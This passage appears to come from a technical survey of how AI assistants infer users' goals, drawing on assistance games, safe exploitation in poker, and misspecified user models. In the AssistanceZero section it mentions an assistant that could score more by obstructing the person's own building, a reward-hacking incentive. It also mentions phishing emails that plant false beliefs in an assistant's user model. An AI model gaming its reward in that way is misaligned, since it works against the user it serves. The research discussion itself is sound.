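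CLIPS assumes that the person's words describe part of a joint plan they have for both players. For each possible goal, it works out a joint plan and uses a language model to estimate how likely the person would be to describe that plan in the words they used. It combines this estimate with the likelihood of the person's movements. CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.55 from the words alone and 0.31 from the movements alone. Human judges averaged 0.67.

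The program then has to choose an action. In one puzzle, the person asks for a red door to be opened, and there are two. The person most likely wants the blue gem but may want the green one. Door 2 gives the quickest route to the blue gem but puts the green one out of reach, while Door 3 leads to both. A policy that averages over the possible goals opens Door 3, because a small delay in reaching the blue gem matters less than being unable to reach the green one. A policy that samples a goal opens Door 2 about 66% of the time. A policy that committed to the blue gem would presumably always open Door 2.

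Sampling did better than averaging in one of the 30 puzzles. The person had moved inefficiently, so CLIPS gave the true goal too low a probability. Averaging then took the wrong action every time, while sampling sometimes picked the true goal and helped. Sampling only partly fixes the problem, because the lower the probability CLIPS gives the true goal, the less often sampling picks it.

The table compares the two policies across all problems. Precision is the share of the program's chosen forms of help that were right, and recall is the share of the right forms of help that it chose.

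| Test | Policy | Precision | Recall | Length of plan, relative to averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gem puzzles | Averaging | 97% | 97% | 1.00 |
| Gem puzzles | Sampling | 91% | 91% | 1.09 |
| Household tasks | Averaging | 87% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Household tasks | Sampling | 59% | 65% | 1.22 |

In these comparisons, the program stopped updating its beliefs once the person had finished giving instructions. Neither policy could then recover from a mistake, and sampling lost the possible advantage of gaining new information, as it can in poker by revealing cards that a more cautious program would never see. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues let CLIPS keep updating as the simulated person moved, later evidence corrected the wrong inference, and averaging chose the right help in all 30 puzzles. Updating was less reliable in the household tasks, where in one case the assistant and the simulated person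 got stuck responding to each other.

Like hindsight optimization, CLIPS does not ask questions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that it should plan over its own future beliefs, so that it can recognise when a question is worth asking.

### When the user knows the helper is learning

Javdani and colleagues assume that people steer as if nobody were helping. But someone who knows an assistant is watching may choose an action to teach the assistant what they want. If selecting the data first and opening the Insert menu first are equally quick, a spreadsheet user might open the menu first to show that they want a chart.

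An assistance game includes this possibility. It has two players, a user and a helper, who act in the same environment and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a hidden goal θ, which only the user knows. The players' policies, π<sub>H</sub> for the human and π<sub>R</sub> for the helper, should together maximise

$$J(\pi_H,\pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1} R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R;\, \theta)\Big]$$

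Here *s* is the visible state, *a*<sup>H</sup> and *a*<sup>R</sup> are the two players' actions, and γ is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. The helper's score depends on the user's real goal, so it gains nothing from merely appearing useful and has a reason to learn that goal before doing anything drastic. In a complete solution, the user chooses actions partly to inform the helper, and the helper interprets them with that in mind. If a designer fixes how the user behaves, the game becomes an assistance POMDP again.

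### AssistanceZero

Earlier experiments with assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. An assistant helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft, in a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, but only the person can see the plan. Each correct change to a block earns both players one point, and each incorrect change loses them one.

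Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that adjusts a policy by trial and error. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. They then rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks and added a training signal for placing the right ones, which raised its share of the house to only 7%. Rewarding only the assistant's own blocks is also dangerous, because the assistant can score more by stopping the person from building so that it can do the work itself.

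AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from acting on it. A neural network uses what has happened so far to predict which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. A search then uses these predictions to evaluate sequences of actions. Because the network updates its predictions after each simulated move by the person, the search can in principle count the information that follows an action as part of that action's value, which hindsight optimization cannot do.

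The method also needs a realistic model of the person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions and compared eight models. The models that only maximised reward built much faster than real people, predicted their actions poorly, and produced the least useful assistants. One of these was close to Boltzmann rationality, which is evidence against relying on that assumption. Models that only imitated the recordings built too slowly. The best results came from combining imitation with planning.

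In the comparison below, one of these combined models stands in for the person. The "pretrained" assistant was trained to predict a builder's next action without access to the plan, much as a code editor predicts the next line. The "fine-tuned" assistant is the pretrained one after further training to imitate an experienced player helping someone else.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
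|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then each built a house four times, in varying order: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. They rated the fine-tuned assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For example, when it built the walls too high and a person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

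The fine-tuned assistant was a weak comparison because it had only about nine recorded sessions of expert help to learn from. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test an assistant trained on people's ratings, the usual method for chatbots, because that method was hard to apply to this game. AssistanceZero learns the best response to a fixed model of the person rather than solving the full assistance game, although some of the recordings used to make that model show people working with a helper. Success is also unusually easy to measure in building, since every block is either right or wrong.

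### Signalling a goal with one action

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) examines what changes when the helper does take the user's awareness into account. In its example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more, starting with the person. A wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side. A tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The robot initially gives the wide shape a probability of 0.2.

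Suppose the person wants the wide shape and puts a block at the side. Ordinary inverse planning asks what someone working alone would do. A perfectly rational person who wants the wide shape would always choose the side, while one who wants the tall shape would choose it half the time. If *b* is the prior for the wide shape, its posterior is

$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

For *b* = 0.2, this is 0.33, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. Putting the first block on top would also have spoiled the wide shape. Whenever the prior is below 1/3, the person cannot get what they want. Assuming a more rational person does not help, because the formula already assumes perfect rationality.

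Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot instead assumes that the person anticipates how an ordinary learner would respond. Someone who wants the tall shape should then start on top, because only the tall shape uses a block there and the ordinary learner would recognise the goal at once. Starting at the side could be misunderstood. With a slightly unreliable learner, the person's expected reward is 1.76 for starting on top and 1.32 for starting at the side. Someone who wants the wide shape still does better by starting at the side. Each first move now identifies one goal, so a block at the side makes the robot certain that the person wants the wide shape, whatever its prior.

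The person loses no reward by signalling, because both first moves are equally good for building the tall shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning solves the whole assistance game whenever every goal has its own distinguishing actions and using them loses no reward. The calculation is fast because its running time grows only in proportion to the number of goals and the number of actions for each player. They have not yet extended the method to actions that narrow down the goals without identifying one, which are probably more common in ordinary work.

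They call the robot *corrigible*, meaning that the user can correct its course. But the user can do this only if they know how to signal. Suppose the prior of 0.2 is accurate and people choose their first move as if they were alone. The ordinary learner always builds the tall shape and is right 80% of the time. The new robot is right about everyone who wants the wide shape, but it misreads everyone who wants the tall shape and happens to start at the side, so it is right only 60% of the time. It does better than the ordinary learner only if more than half of the people who want the tall shape signal deliberately.

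Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge earlier doubts about this kind of sensitivity but reply that their robot at least gives people a way to get either shape, which the ordinary learner does not. They tested the method only in calculations, so they have no evidence about how many people would discover the signal. In the robot-arm study, some users learned within a few attempts to steer just enough to indicate the object they wanted, while others kept fighting the arm.

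## Limiting the loss when the opponent model is wrong

A best response to an opponent model can lose heavily when the model is wrong. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, measured this in two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. For each of seven poker programs, they counted how often the program took each action in each kind of situation, usually across five million hands, and computed a best response to those frequencies. They then played each response against all seven programs and a near-equilibrium one.

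The table shows the results for A60, one of the weakest programs, in thousandths of a small bet per hand. For scale, a player who always folds loses 750.

| Strategy | Against A60 | Average over all eight opponents | Average without A60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to A60 | 2,170 | −142 | −472 |
| Restricted response to A60 | 582 | 78 | 7 |
| Near-equilibrium play | 93 | 56 | 51 |

The best response to A60 lost to every other opponent. The best responses to the other six programs all lost to A60, even though near-equilibrium play beat A60 comfortably. The restricted response, explained below, gave up most of the winnings against A60 but roughly broke even against the rest.

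The average over all eight programs overstates how well both responses would do against an unknown opponent, because it includes the program they were designed to beat. Suppose the opponent is A60 with some probability, and is otherwise equally likely to be any of the other seven. On these figures, near-equilibrium play earns the most if that probability is below about 8%, the restricted response earns the most between 8% and 23%, and the best response earns the most above 23%. These thresholds assume that opponents never adapt, but someone who studied the best response could win far more from it than these programs did.

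A slightly wrong model can also lose much of its value. Two of the programs, S1239 and S1399, came from the same method and differed only in how long it had run. The best response to S1239 beat it by 106, but the best response to S1399 beat S1239 by only 75. Restricted responses to the same two programs beat S1239 by 111 and 105.

### The best strategy within a loss limit

Suppose a program plays rock-paper-scissors for one point a round and models its opponent as playing rock 50% of the time and paper and scissors 25% each. Always playing paper gains an average of 0.25 points a round if the model is right, but loses one point a round to an opponent who always plays scissors. Choosing each move at random with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent.

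A simple compromise is to flip a biased coin before each round and play paper on heads and a random move on tails. The table compares this with the strategies that gain the most within a given loss limit.

| Strategy | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Gain if the model is right | Worst possible average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 |
| Always paper in 10% of rounds, otherwise uniform | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.025 | 0.1 |
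| Best with a limit of 0.1 | 0.333 | 0.433 | 0.233 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Best with a limit of 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Always paper | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

With a limit of 0.1, the best strategy gains twice as much as the coin flip. The coin flip plays paper more often by reducing rock and scissors equally. It loses 0.1 to a player who always chooses scissors but nothing to one who always chooses paper, so it doesn't use the full limit against the second. The best strategy plays paper more often by reducing only scissors, the move that loses to rock. It loses 0.1 to both of those players and gains 0.2 against one who always chooses rock, the most likely move under the model.

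McCracken and Bowling (2004) introduced such loss limits in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*. They call a strategy ε-safe if its expected payoff is never more than ε below what the player could guarantee. The gain often grows fastest while ε is small. In the table, a third of the maximum risk brings two-thirds of the maximum gain, and Johanson and colleagues found curves of the same general shape in poker.

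Some games don't allow such a favorable trade-off. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) examines matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. In this game, each extra unit of gain when the opponent model is right adds exactly one unit to the possible shortfall when it is wrong.

### Restricted Nash responses

Finding the best ε-safe strategy directly was impractical in large games. Johanson and colleagues instead changed the game. In their version, the opponent must follow the model *m* with probability *p* and can otherwise play anything. The program's equilibrium strategy in this modified game is its restricted Nash response. It maximises

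$$p\,u(\sigma,m) + (1-p)\min_{\sigma'} u(\sigma,\sigma')$$

where *u* is the program's expected winnings, σ is its own strategy and σ′ is whatever the free part of the opponent does. At *p* = 0 the answer is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and at *p* = 1 it is a best response to the model.

Johanson and colleagues proved that every restricted Nash response is the best strategy against the model within some loss limit. Let ε be the most the response can lose compared with the value of the game. If another strategy also lost at most ε but won more against the model, its first term in the formula would be larger and its second term at least as large, so the original response would not have maximized the formula.

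The designer still has to choose *p*. Johanson and colleagues give the example of a new version of a known program that probably plays 75% of its hands as before. In the rock-paper-scissors example, *p* = 0.75 gives the strategy in the fourth row of the table, which never plays scissors and plays paper twice as often as rock. If *p* is below 2/3, the model has no effect on the strategy, because the free part of the opponent can play enough paper and scissors to make the overall mix uniform. If *p* is above 8/9, the strategy is to always play paper.

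A small change in *p* can therefore change the risk a lot, and *p* does not measure how much the program might lose. Johanson and colleagues adjusted *p* for each opponent until the worst-case loss was about a tenth of a small bet. They calculated that loss in a simplified version of poker, so it could differ in the full game.

They also tested a program that chose among four prepared responses according to how well each had done so far. When the four were restricted responses, it won more than near-equilibrium play did against two competition programs it had no model of. It did poorly when they were best responses. In a real match, the program is unlikely to have studied its opponent beforehand, so this test is better evidence for restricted responses than the results against known programs.

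### Trusting the model only where there are data

A single value of *p* treats every part of the model as equally reliable. In poker, a program may see thousands of decisions before the shared cards appear and only two or three in a rare situation at the end of a hand. Where it has seen none, the model needs a default guess, and Johanson and colleagues assumed that the opponent would call.

In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, Johanson and Bowling (2009) found that restricted Nash responses exploited mistakes in models built by watching an overly aggressive program called Orange. As *p* rose, the responses kept doing better against the model but eventually did worse against Orange itself. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising *p* made the responses both riskier and less profitable. The responses also failed when the data came from Orange playing against itself, because those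 games left many situations unexplored.

A data-biased response sets the probability separately for each situation *I*, based on the number of times *n* the program has seen the opponent act there. One version uses

$$P(I) = P_{\max}\,\frac{n_I}{s+n_I}$$

where *P*<sub>max</sub> is the most the program will ever rely on the model and *s* controls how quickly its reliance grows. If both are 1, the opponent must follow the model half the time after one observation and 90% of the time after nine. With no observations the probability is zero, so the program prepares for the worst and doesn't need a default guess.

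Johanson and Bowling also tried relying fully on the model after a single observation. This removed the default guess but still overfitted, so inaccurate frequencies were enough to cause overfitting. Requiring ten observations, or increasing reliance gradually, prevented the overfitting. The gradual version did better than equilibrium play with any amount of data, but only slightly better with 100 or 1,000 games. It could also learn from games that Orange had played against itself.

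The formula has a Bayesian interpretation. A prior can be worth a certain number of imaginary observations, and *s* is the largest number allowed. The response does as well as possible under the least favourable prior of that strength. A designer who doesn't know which prior to use can choose *s* instead.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

McCracken and Bowling let the loss limit change during a match. Their rule is

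$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = \varepsilon_t + f(t+1) + V_t - r^*$$

Here *V*<sub>*t*</sub> is what the program's strategy would earn on average against the opponent's actual move, and *r*\* is what it could have guaranteed. The limit rises when the model works and falls when it fails. The small allowance *f* shrinks over time but always lets the program try again. In rock-paper-scissors, *f* was 1/*t*, so the program can expect to lose at most about 7.5 points over 1,000 rounds, and the average loss per round approaches zero as the match goes on.

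When this rule was applied to 24 programs from a rock-paper-scissors competition, 15 scored significantly higher and none scored significantly lower. The weaker programs gained the most, since their models were wrong more often. A program that played at random came 20th out of 25 in the original tournament, so a guarantee against losing on average was not enough to do well.

*Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) removed even that small expected loss. The paper disproved its authors' earlier conjecture that a program could not exploit an opponent without risking the value of the game (Jeary and Turrini, 2023, *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*). The program keeps a running total of "gifts", the amounts it has gained beyond the value of the game from the opponent's mistakes. In one version, it plays an equilibrium strategy until the total covers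 the worst possible loss from a best response.

Suppose the value of the game is zero, the opponent's mistakes give the program 0.2 a round, and the best response could lose 1. After five rounds the balance is 1, so the program can try the best response once. If the opponent was setting a trap and takes the full point, the balance returns to zero, and the program has done no worse overall than the value of the game. If the best response earns 0.5, the balance rises to 1.5. *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* (Damer and Gini, 2017) describes another version, in which the program adjusts its strategy as far as the balance allows instead of waiting until the balance covers a full best response.

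Winnings from lucky cards don't count as a gift, because a player can win a hand even when the opponent made no mistake. The program therefore assumes that the opponent played as well as possible apart from the action it saw, and adds to its total only what it would have gained on average.

In rock-paper-scissors, the balance would never grow, because uniform play breaks even against every opponent, including one who always plays rock. The program would therefore never start to exploit anyone. McCracken and Bowling's small allowance avoids this problem. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) proves that a program can exploit poor play in repeated games with "essentially no expected risk" by combining equilibrium play with a learning method that limits regret.

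Ganzfried and Sandholm's method also needs an exact equilibrium strategy, which nobody can compute for the largest forms of poker. Jeary and Turrini replace the value of the game with the worst-case result of the program's existing fixed strategy. The program's expected result is then never below that worst case, but this is a weak guarantee if the original strategy was poor.

### Checking the finished strategy

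*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, July 2026) combines several of these ideas in a method called CS-RNR. It learns about an opponent during a match and calculates the worst-case loss of each new strategy before playing it.

The program starts with an equilibrium strategy and counts the opponent's actions in groups of similar situations. It uses these counts to calculate a confidence sequence, a range for each action's true frequency that remains valid however often the program checks it. An ordinary 95% interval is designed for a single check, so a program that checked after every hand would eventually find a false pattern. With a confidence sequence, the chance of finding even one false pattern during the match is at most 5%, provided that the opponent's strategy is fixed and some simplifying assumptions hold.

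Suppose an equilibrium player would raise 30% of the time in some group of situations, and the estimated range for this opponent's raising frequency is 45% to 75%. The program acts on a difference only if the whole range is more than ten percentage points from the equilibrium frequency, as it is here. It then assumes the opponent raises 45% of the time, the end of the range nearest to equilibrium, rather than 60%, the middle. This gives up some possible winnings but is less likely to exaggerate a weakness.

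The program next computes restricted responses to this model at increasing levels of *p*. For each response, it calculates how much the strongest possible opponent could win. If that amount is within a set limit, the program can play the response. Otherwise it tries a lower *p* or returns to equilibrium. The calculation of the strongest opponent's winnings does not use the model, so an error in the model can still reduce the program's own winnings but cannot make it exceed the limit.

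Li and Huang tested the method in Leduc hold'em, the six-card game described earlier, with a budget of 0.15 chips per hand. The 24 opponents played fixed strategies for 800 hands. Half made one or two serious mistakes, and the others deviated slightly in many situations. The table shows the average gain over equilibrium play late in the match.

| Method | Gain per hand | Largest worst-case loss of any strategy used |
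|---|---|---|
| Best response to the opponent's true strategy | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Best response only after trial hands confirm a profit | 0.034 | No limit |
| Best response half the time, otherwise equilibrium | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with *p* fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| CS-RNR | 0.209 | 0.150 |

Li and Huang emphasise that CS-RNR gained 6.2 times as much as the method that waits for confirmation, and 5.8 times as much in a version of Liar's Dice. But that method was the weakest alternative, and it lost money to three opponents because it kept paying for trial hands without reaching a decision. A fixed *p* of 0.5 earned nearly as much as CS-RNR and also stayed within the budget. The result held when Li and Huang chose the value of *p* using one group of opponents and tested it on the other.

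The final check therefore added little to the winnings in this test. Its advantage is that the risk is known before play begins. In a test with six of the opponents, a fixed *p* of 0.7 gained more than 0.5 did, but its worst-case loss was 0.248, which a designer would not have known was well over the budget without calculating it.

The budget greatly reduced losses to opponents who adapted. Against one that always played the best response to the program's current strategy, CS-RNR lost at most 0.063 chips per hand, while the same program without a budget lost 1.79. Another opponent showed an obvious weakness, then switched to punishing the program for exploiting it. The program lost 0.009 chips per hand to this opponent with the budget and 1.25 without it. Across three games and 36,000 hands, no expected loss exceeded the calculated limit by more than a small numerical tolerance. This mostly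 confirms that the software works, since the limit is mathematically guaranteed if the calculation is correct.

The program's main difficulty was collecting enough evidence. It exploited only 13 of the 24 opponents and gained less than a fifth of what perfect knowledge would have earned. In a larger version of Leduc, three opponents made mistakes worth at least 1.3 chips per hand to a perfect best response, but CS-RNR gained nothing from them in 800 hands because the relevant situation came up too rarely. Longer matches helped against opponents who made many small mistakes. In the original game, the program acted on 1 of 12 such opponents after 800 hands and 7 after 5,000.

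A program may need to take risks both to learn about an opponent and to exploit what it has learned. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) applies a loss limit to both, so a strategy chosen to reveal the opponent's hidden cards must also stay within that limit.

The budget applies to each hand, so a budget of 0.15 chips allows an expected loss of 120 chips over 800 hands. Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule allows no expected loss over the match relative to the value of the game. CS-RNR's check also has to search the whole game. This takes about three milliseconds in Leduc but is impossible in full-scale poker, where Li and Huang would need a reliable approximation.

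### From opponents to users

All these guarantees rely on the game being zero-sum, meaning that one player wins what the other loses. A rational opponent will then try to hold the program down to the value of the game, so it makes sense to plan for the worst case. The argument in *why you should minimax in two player zero sum games* does not extend to other kinds of game. Helping someone is not zero-sum, since the user usually benefits.

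The assistant also has no equivalent of an equilibrium strategy that is safe with every user. Even doing nothing fails a user who is stuck. The table uses the utilities from the threshold example to show, for each user, how much worse each action is than the best one.

| Action | Loss if the user wants help | Loss if the user doesn't | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the help window | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
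| Ask | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Do nothing | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |

By this measure, asking is the safest default. It still has the smallest maximum loss, 0.50, even when the user is concentrating and a needless question does more harm. Silence is safest if the designer counts only the harm the assistant causes and ignores the help it fails to give. Whether to count harm this way is a judgement about responsibility that the designer cannot get from the user model.

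A strict limit on the worst case can rule out useful help. Suppose a designer forbids any action that could leave the user more than 0.3 worse off than silence would. The assistant can ask, but it can never open the window, even if it is 95% sure that the user wants help. Asking is worth 0.84 on average, compared with 0.95 for opening the window. If the user is concentrating, even asking breaks the limit, so the assistant must stay silent, which is worth 0.42 on average. Better evidence about the user would not lift these restrictions unless it made the assistant completely certain.

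Poker researchers have made similar criticisms. Davis (2015) notes that a strategy's worst-case loss does not reflect how likely the worst case is, and is often a poor predictor of how the strategy will do against actual opponents. Ganzfried and Sun (2016), in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*, consider it "excessively conservative" to assume that an opponent who departs from the model will play the perfect counter-strategy. They suggest preparing for opponents who differ slightly from the model. They also prove that a small enough error in the model can reduce the expected payoff only slightly, even if the player uses a best response to the model, though the bound weakens as the number of possible actions grows.

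An assistant can do something similar by considering a range of probabilities. If the chance that the user wants help is between 0.5 and 0.75, asking is worth at least 0.70 and doing nothing at most 0.60. Asking is also better than opening the window throughout this range, so the assistant doesn't need a more precise estimate. The range must include the true probability, though. If that were 0.2, doing nothing would be better.

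A limit on the worst-case loss can also be too weak. Damer and Gini describe games in which the opponent has a punishing move that gives the program the same bad result whatever it does. Every strategy then has the same worst case, so the limit excludes none of them and the program plays the best response to its model. A user who quits the spreadsheet before any help arrives has much the same effect. A designer who judges each action only by its worst possible result would then rate a careful suggestion no safer than a reckless one.

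Damer and Gini's own method distinguishes an opponent who wants to hurt the program from one who is pursuing their own interests. It assumes that the other player follows the prediction with some probability and otherwise does what is best for themselves, and it separately limits the worst-case loss. An assistant using this method would prepare for a user who sensibly pursues a different goal from the predicted one, which is more plausible than a user who is trying to make the assistant fail.

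The idea behind data-biased responses is easier to apply to assistants. An assistant that has often seen someone make charts but never edit a shared budget can rely on its model of that person for charts and ask when they edit the budget. The home assistant from An and colleagues works on the same principle. In a new situation, though, a poker program prepares for the strongest opponent, whereas an assistant would usually do better to start from what most users want.

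Ganzfried and Sandholm's running balance is harder to apply. An assistant could track how much time it had saved a user and take more risks as the total grew, but a hundred saved clicks do not make up for a deleted file, whereas poker winnings and losses are both money. The time saved also belongs to the user, who may not want the assistant to risk it.

Li and Huang's separation of the model from the final check is useful when software controls the effects of an action. If an assistant puts a draft chart on a new sheet that the user can delete with one click, it can establish that the harm is small whatever the user wanted. For most kinds of help, it cannot calculate an exact limit on the harm, because nobody has a complete list of what users might do next or how much each result would matter to them.

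*Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* tests one of these approaches with a person. A table-tennis robot learns to prepare for a human player's serves. It considers a set of strategies that very probably includes the player's real one, and departs from safe play only after it has observed the player enough. Because the player is an opponent, the experiment provides little evidence about whether the same caution would suit someone who wants help.

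Some assistants face opponents, such as the sender of a phishing email that plants false information in the assistant's model of the user. A sender who knew how the assistant worked could choose the most damaging message. A strict limit on the worst-case loss is easier to justify for actions that such a message might trigger, like sending money or sharing a file, than for opening a help window.

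## What happens when the user model is wrong

A loss limit reduces the damage from a wrong model but does not correct the model. The right correction depends on the kind of error, and collecting more data can make some errors worse.

| Error | Example in the spreadsheet | Does more data cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data | The program has seen one visit to the Insert menu | Usually |
| Missing hypothesis | The user wants to filter rows, but the program considers only charts and formatting | No, the program becomes surer of a wrong goal |
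| Wrong behaviour model | The program assumes the user knows every command | No, it misreads the new data in the same way |
| Outdated model | The user has learned the software and no longer wants help | Only if recent data count for more |

New data may not correct even the program's first error if its own suggestions produced those data. In the Lumière studies, for example, hidden experts mistook users' compliance with their suggestions for confirmation that they had guessed correctly.

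An outdated model is harder to correct the longer the program has collected data on the user. Suppose someone accepts 80 of 100 offers of help, then learns the software and refuses every later offer. If the program weights all its records equally, its estimated chance of acceptance falls below the threshold of about 0.57 from the earlier example only after 41 refusals. If the user had accepted 800 of 1,000 offers, it would take 401. A program that counted only the last 20 offers would stop offering help after about six refusals, but its estimates would be less stable for users who had not changed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that several methods designed to account for people's mistakes still assume that their behaviour does not change over time.

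### A goal the program never considered

Suppose a user opens the Data menu ten times while trying to filter some rows. The program considers only two goals, making a chart (A) and formatting (B). The table gives its assumptions about which menu a user with each goal would open. It also includes a third hypothesis, "none of these", which makes all three menus equally likely.

| Hypothesis | Insert | Format | Data |
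|---|---|---|---|
| A: the user wants a chart | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| B: the user wants formatting | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| None of these | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Without the third hypothesis, and with equal priors, the probability of a chart after ten visits is

$$P(A) = \frac{0.3^{10}}{0.3^{10} + 0.2^{10}} = 0.98$$

After 20 visits, the probability of A is 99.97%. The user has done nothing to suggest a chart, but each visit to the Data menu is 1.5 times as likely under A as under B. If "none of these" is included with the same prior as the other two, its probability reaches 74% after ten visits and A's falls to 26%, so the program no longer opens the chart dialog. After 20 visits, "none of these" reaches 89%. The random type in the opponent models served the same purpose as "none of these".

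Adding the hypothesis "none of these" makes the program slower to recognise a goal that is on its list. If the user did want a chart and opened Insert six times, Data three times and Format once, the program would be 88% sure of a chart instead of almost certain. If "none of these" has a prior of 1%, it takes 38 visits to the Data menu to overtake A.

None of the three hypotheses predicts the user's behaviour well. Ten consecutive visits to the Data menu would have a probability of about 1 in 170,000 under A and about 1 in 59,000 under "none of these". If the hypothesis were that the user wants a filter and opens the Data menu 90% of the time, the probability would be 0.35. The program's list doesn't include that hypothesis, so the program can detect that the list is inadequate but can't infer what the user wants. Asking an open question would be more useful at this point than offering a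 choice between a chart and formatting.

### Wrong assumptions about how people choose

A complete list of goals is not enough if people pursue them differently from how the program assumes. With unlimited data, an inverse reinforcement learning program settles on a reward function that would produce the observed behaviour if its behaviour model were right. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out when this reward function is still good enough even though the behaviour model is wrong. One standard requires the reward function to have the same best policies as the person's real preferences. A stricter standard requires it to rank every policy in the same order.

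A model that assumes people always act optimally fails both standards if they ever act otherwise. Boltzmann rationality meets the first standard for anyone who takes every action occasionally and the best action most often. It meets the stricter standard only if the error is in the rationality parameter β. Even then, a wrong β can make the program too sure of the right goal, as in the earlier menu example, and so lead to bad decisions about when to help.

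None of the standard models tolerates an error about how much the person discounts later rewards or about what each action leads to. In 2022, Skalse and Abate expected small errors of this kind to do little damage, but in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they proved that this is not guaranteed.

To see why, imagine a reward function that adds 900 points when the user opens a menu and subtracts 1,000 one step later. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.90, the later loss counts as 900 and the two amounts cancel. A program that assumes this rate cannot infer from behaviour whether the two amounts are part of the user's preferences. If the user's real rate is 0.91, the loss counts as 910. A plan based on this reward function would then count opening the menu as a 10-point loss and avoid it, even if the user would gain a point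 by opening it. The 2024 proof relies on pairs of reward functions that are equivalent at one rate and very different at another. The error can be about 0.5 however close the assumed rate is to the real one, on a scale where 0 means the same ranking of policies and 1 means the opposite ranking.

These are worst cases, and few people have preferences that look like a gain of 900 followed by a loss of 1,000. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a program could avoid some of the problem by considering only certain kinds of reward function, as long as the true one is among them. Their result shows that inference isn't guaranteed to be accurate, but not how often it fails with real users.

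*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more favourable result for a person who is slightly mistaken about the aim of a task and acts on that mistake in every environment. With enough data, the inferred reward function works about as well in a new environment as the person does. This does not contradict the 2024 theorem, because the result assumes that a single reward function close to the true one explains all the person's behaviour. Someone who chooses badly in one program because they don't know a shortcut, but well in another, may not fit that assumption.

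### Misjudging the user's options

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies programs that are wrong about which options a person was choosing from. In its example, a shop sells a cheap packet of peanuts and a smaller, more expensive one with flashy packaging. A shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. If a robot assumes the shopper saw both packets, it infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

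A system with a wrong user model can even infer the opposite of what the user prefers. Suppose a spreadsheet user knows two ways to do a task, one with eight steps and one with ten, and chooses the shorter. The program incorrectly models the choice as one between methods with three, five and eight steps. Assume that preferences for fewer steps and for more steps are equally likely at first, and that the user is Boltzmann-rational with each step worth one unit and β = 1. The program then assigns a 99% probability to the user preferring more steps. With the right options, it would assign an 88% probability to the user preferring fewer.

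Freedman and colleagues compared several versions of this error in simulations. A simulated person demonstrated the best route they could across a grid containing lava, and a robot inferred what the person cared about. The table shows the average reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. A negative number means the error helped.

| Robot's error about the options | Did the person have the best option? | Average loss |
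|---|---|---|
| Left out some the person had | Yes | 0.04 |
| Added some the person lacked | Yes | −0.04 |
| Both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Added some the person lacked | No | 0.228 |
| Both | No | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero for every kind of error, so the robot often behaved as well as it would have with the right options. The high average in the last row came from a few very bad cases, including one with a loss of 24.7. In these cases, as with the eight-step user, the person's choice was the worst one on the robot's list.

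Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a longer list of options, which makes such cases less likely. A longer list would barely help in the spreadsheet example, because even with the ten-step method added, the program would still assign a 95% probability to the user liking extra steps. The shopper's robot already has a longer list than the shopper. Both programs need to include the hypothesis that the person does not know about the better option.

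### Does uncertainty make a system accept correction?

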